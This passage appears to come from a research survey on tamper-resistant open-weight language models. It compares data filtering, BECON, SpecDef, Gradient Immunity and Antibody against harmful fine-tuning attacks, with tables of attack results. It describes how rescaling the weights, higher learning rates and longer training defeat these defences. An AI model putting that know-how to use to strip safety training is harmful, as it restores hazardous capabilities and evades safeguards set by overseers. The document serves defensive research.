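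In the 2026 rerun, Rosati and colleagues attacked the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered one, each with and without rescaled attention matrices. They trained all the weights on 1,172 of the test's own questions, using plain gradient steps in batches of four, and held out another 100 to test the result. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across three seeds after 293 updates.

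| Model | Median updates to 60% on training questions | Training questions | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 |

Rescaling closed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the training questions, and slowing the unfiltered model reversed it. This is still evidence against a guarantee despite the short budget, because an attack that works quickly is enough to refute one. There were only three seeds, but rescaling raised the filtered model's training accuracy by about twice the variation between runs, so the effect is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

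The rerun gives much weaker support to the claim in the paper's introduction that the original resistance was simply an artifact of how the weights represent the model. By the paper's reasoning, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but reported no attempt to speed up the unfiltered one, which might then have been the faster of the two again. On unseen questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points lower than the ordinary unfiltered one, although a difference that small on 100 questions could be chance.

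Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to take the test rather than learning biology. The rerun used the full set of questions, including those that a model can guess from the form of the answers. The filtered model's 45.3% on unseen questions is about what it would score by always choosing the longest answer.

The original attacks lasted 34 times as many steps and used scientific text. The rerun didn't repeat them on rescaled models, so it doesn't show whether filtering still helps over 10,000 steps against an attacker who rescales first. The learning rate could matter as much as the representation. In the February sweep by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model rose only from 41% to 48% in 510 steps at a rate of 0.00001, but passed 60% in about 126 steps at three times that rate. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between the two, though their attacks also differed in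 other ways.

Two months before the rerun, Casper and colleagues, who include several members of the Deep Ignorance team, wrote that researchers increasingly see data curation as a key protection against tampering. The rerun is a good reason not to treat filtering as a guarantee, but it does not overturn the finding that filtered models did better than the alternatives in the longest attacks.

A certificate for fine-tuning would also not cover another weakness O'Brien and colleagues found. Filtered models could answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

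### Flat regions and chosen data

Newer proposals try to slow harmful training without blocking all training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* starts from the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Earlier defences tried to make it large for harmful data. But in the bowl with $C=10{,}000$, where $\kappa$ is also 10,000, an attacker who starts at $u=1$ and $v=0$ reaches the minimum in one step at a rate of 0.0001. The attacker also has to face small gradients, and the paper proves a bound that includes both conditions. In slightly simplified form, the loss that remains after $t$ steps satisfies

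$$L(\theta_t)-L^*\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3t}\big(L(\theta_0)-L^*\big)\;-\;\eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. A large $\kappa$ keeps the first term close to its starting value, and small gradients keep the second term small.

This is a lower bound on the remaining loss, which is what a certificate needs. But it covers only attackers who use plain gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, with a fixed learning rate below a limit set by the curvature. It also assumes that the loss has positive curvature everywhere and in every direction, which isn't true of a language model. Like the bound based on $G$, it depends on gradients all along the attacker's path, which the defender can't measure in advance.

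The paper's method, BECON, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds two kinds of penalty. The flatness penalty makes a single harmful step less effective, much as Booster does. It gives extra weight to the examples that such a step would affect most. The curvature penalty increases the spread of curvature on harmful data, which BECON estimates with little computation from the gradients of small groups of examples. In a test that simulated a fine-tuning service, ordinary safety training left a harmful score of 23.9%. Adding the curvature penalty alone lowered it to 20.1%, the flatness penalty alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

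The open-weight tests used LoRA, AdamW and purely harmful data, so the proof doesn't cover them. The table gives the harmful score of a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights.

| Passes over the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

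BECON gave excellent protection for ten passes, but almost none compared with the other defences after 100. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. Increasing it from 0.00001 to 0.0001 raised the harmful score after five passes from 1.0% to 47.9%. The bound also weakens under these conditions, because its second term grows with both the learning rate and the number of steps. BECON also lowered scores on two reasoning tests by about 4 to 5 percentage points.

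A reparameterization can also remove flatness, as in the earlier two-weight model. Rosati and colleagues report that reparameterizations that flatten the loss are even easier to defeat than those that sharpen it. BECON changes the model through training, so their result doesn't settle how well BECON would withstand a rescaling attack.

*Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, a July 2026 paper by Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, addresses SpecDef's effect on harmless training by controlling curvature for chosen data. In October, Rosati and colleagues said that its guarantees hold under specified attack assumptions and that its changes to the model leave the outputs the same. Any model changed this way has an undefended counterpart with identical outputs. A guarantee of this kind therefore can't cover attackers who recover that counterpart,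 unless it accounts for the effort needed to do so.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) states its assumption about the data. It adds a layer meant to block harmful examples, so that they produce no gradient and the model learns nothing from them. The safeguard can persist if the layer blocks every harmful example but fails once some get through, so the attack set contains only datasets that the layer blocks completely. Someone who holds the weights could also change the layer itself.

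Some of these assumptions are easier to meet in a fine-tuning service, where the company fixes the optimizer, learning rate and representation of the weights. *Antibody* uses this control. It first trains the model into a region where the loss on harmful examples is flat, so their gradients are negligible when the customer's run begins, and then reweights the customer's examples during the run. A certificate for such a service would need to cover only the datasets customers can upload, but it would still have to bound the gradients that the worst of those datasets could produce by the end of the run.
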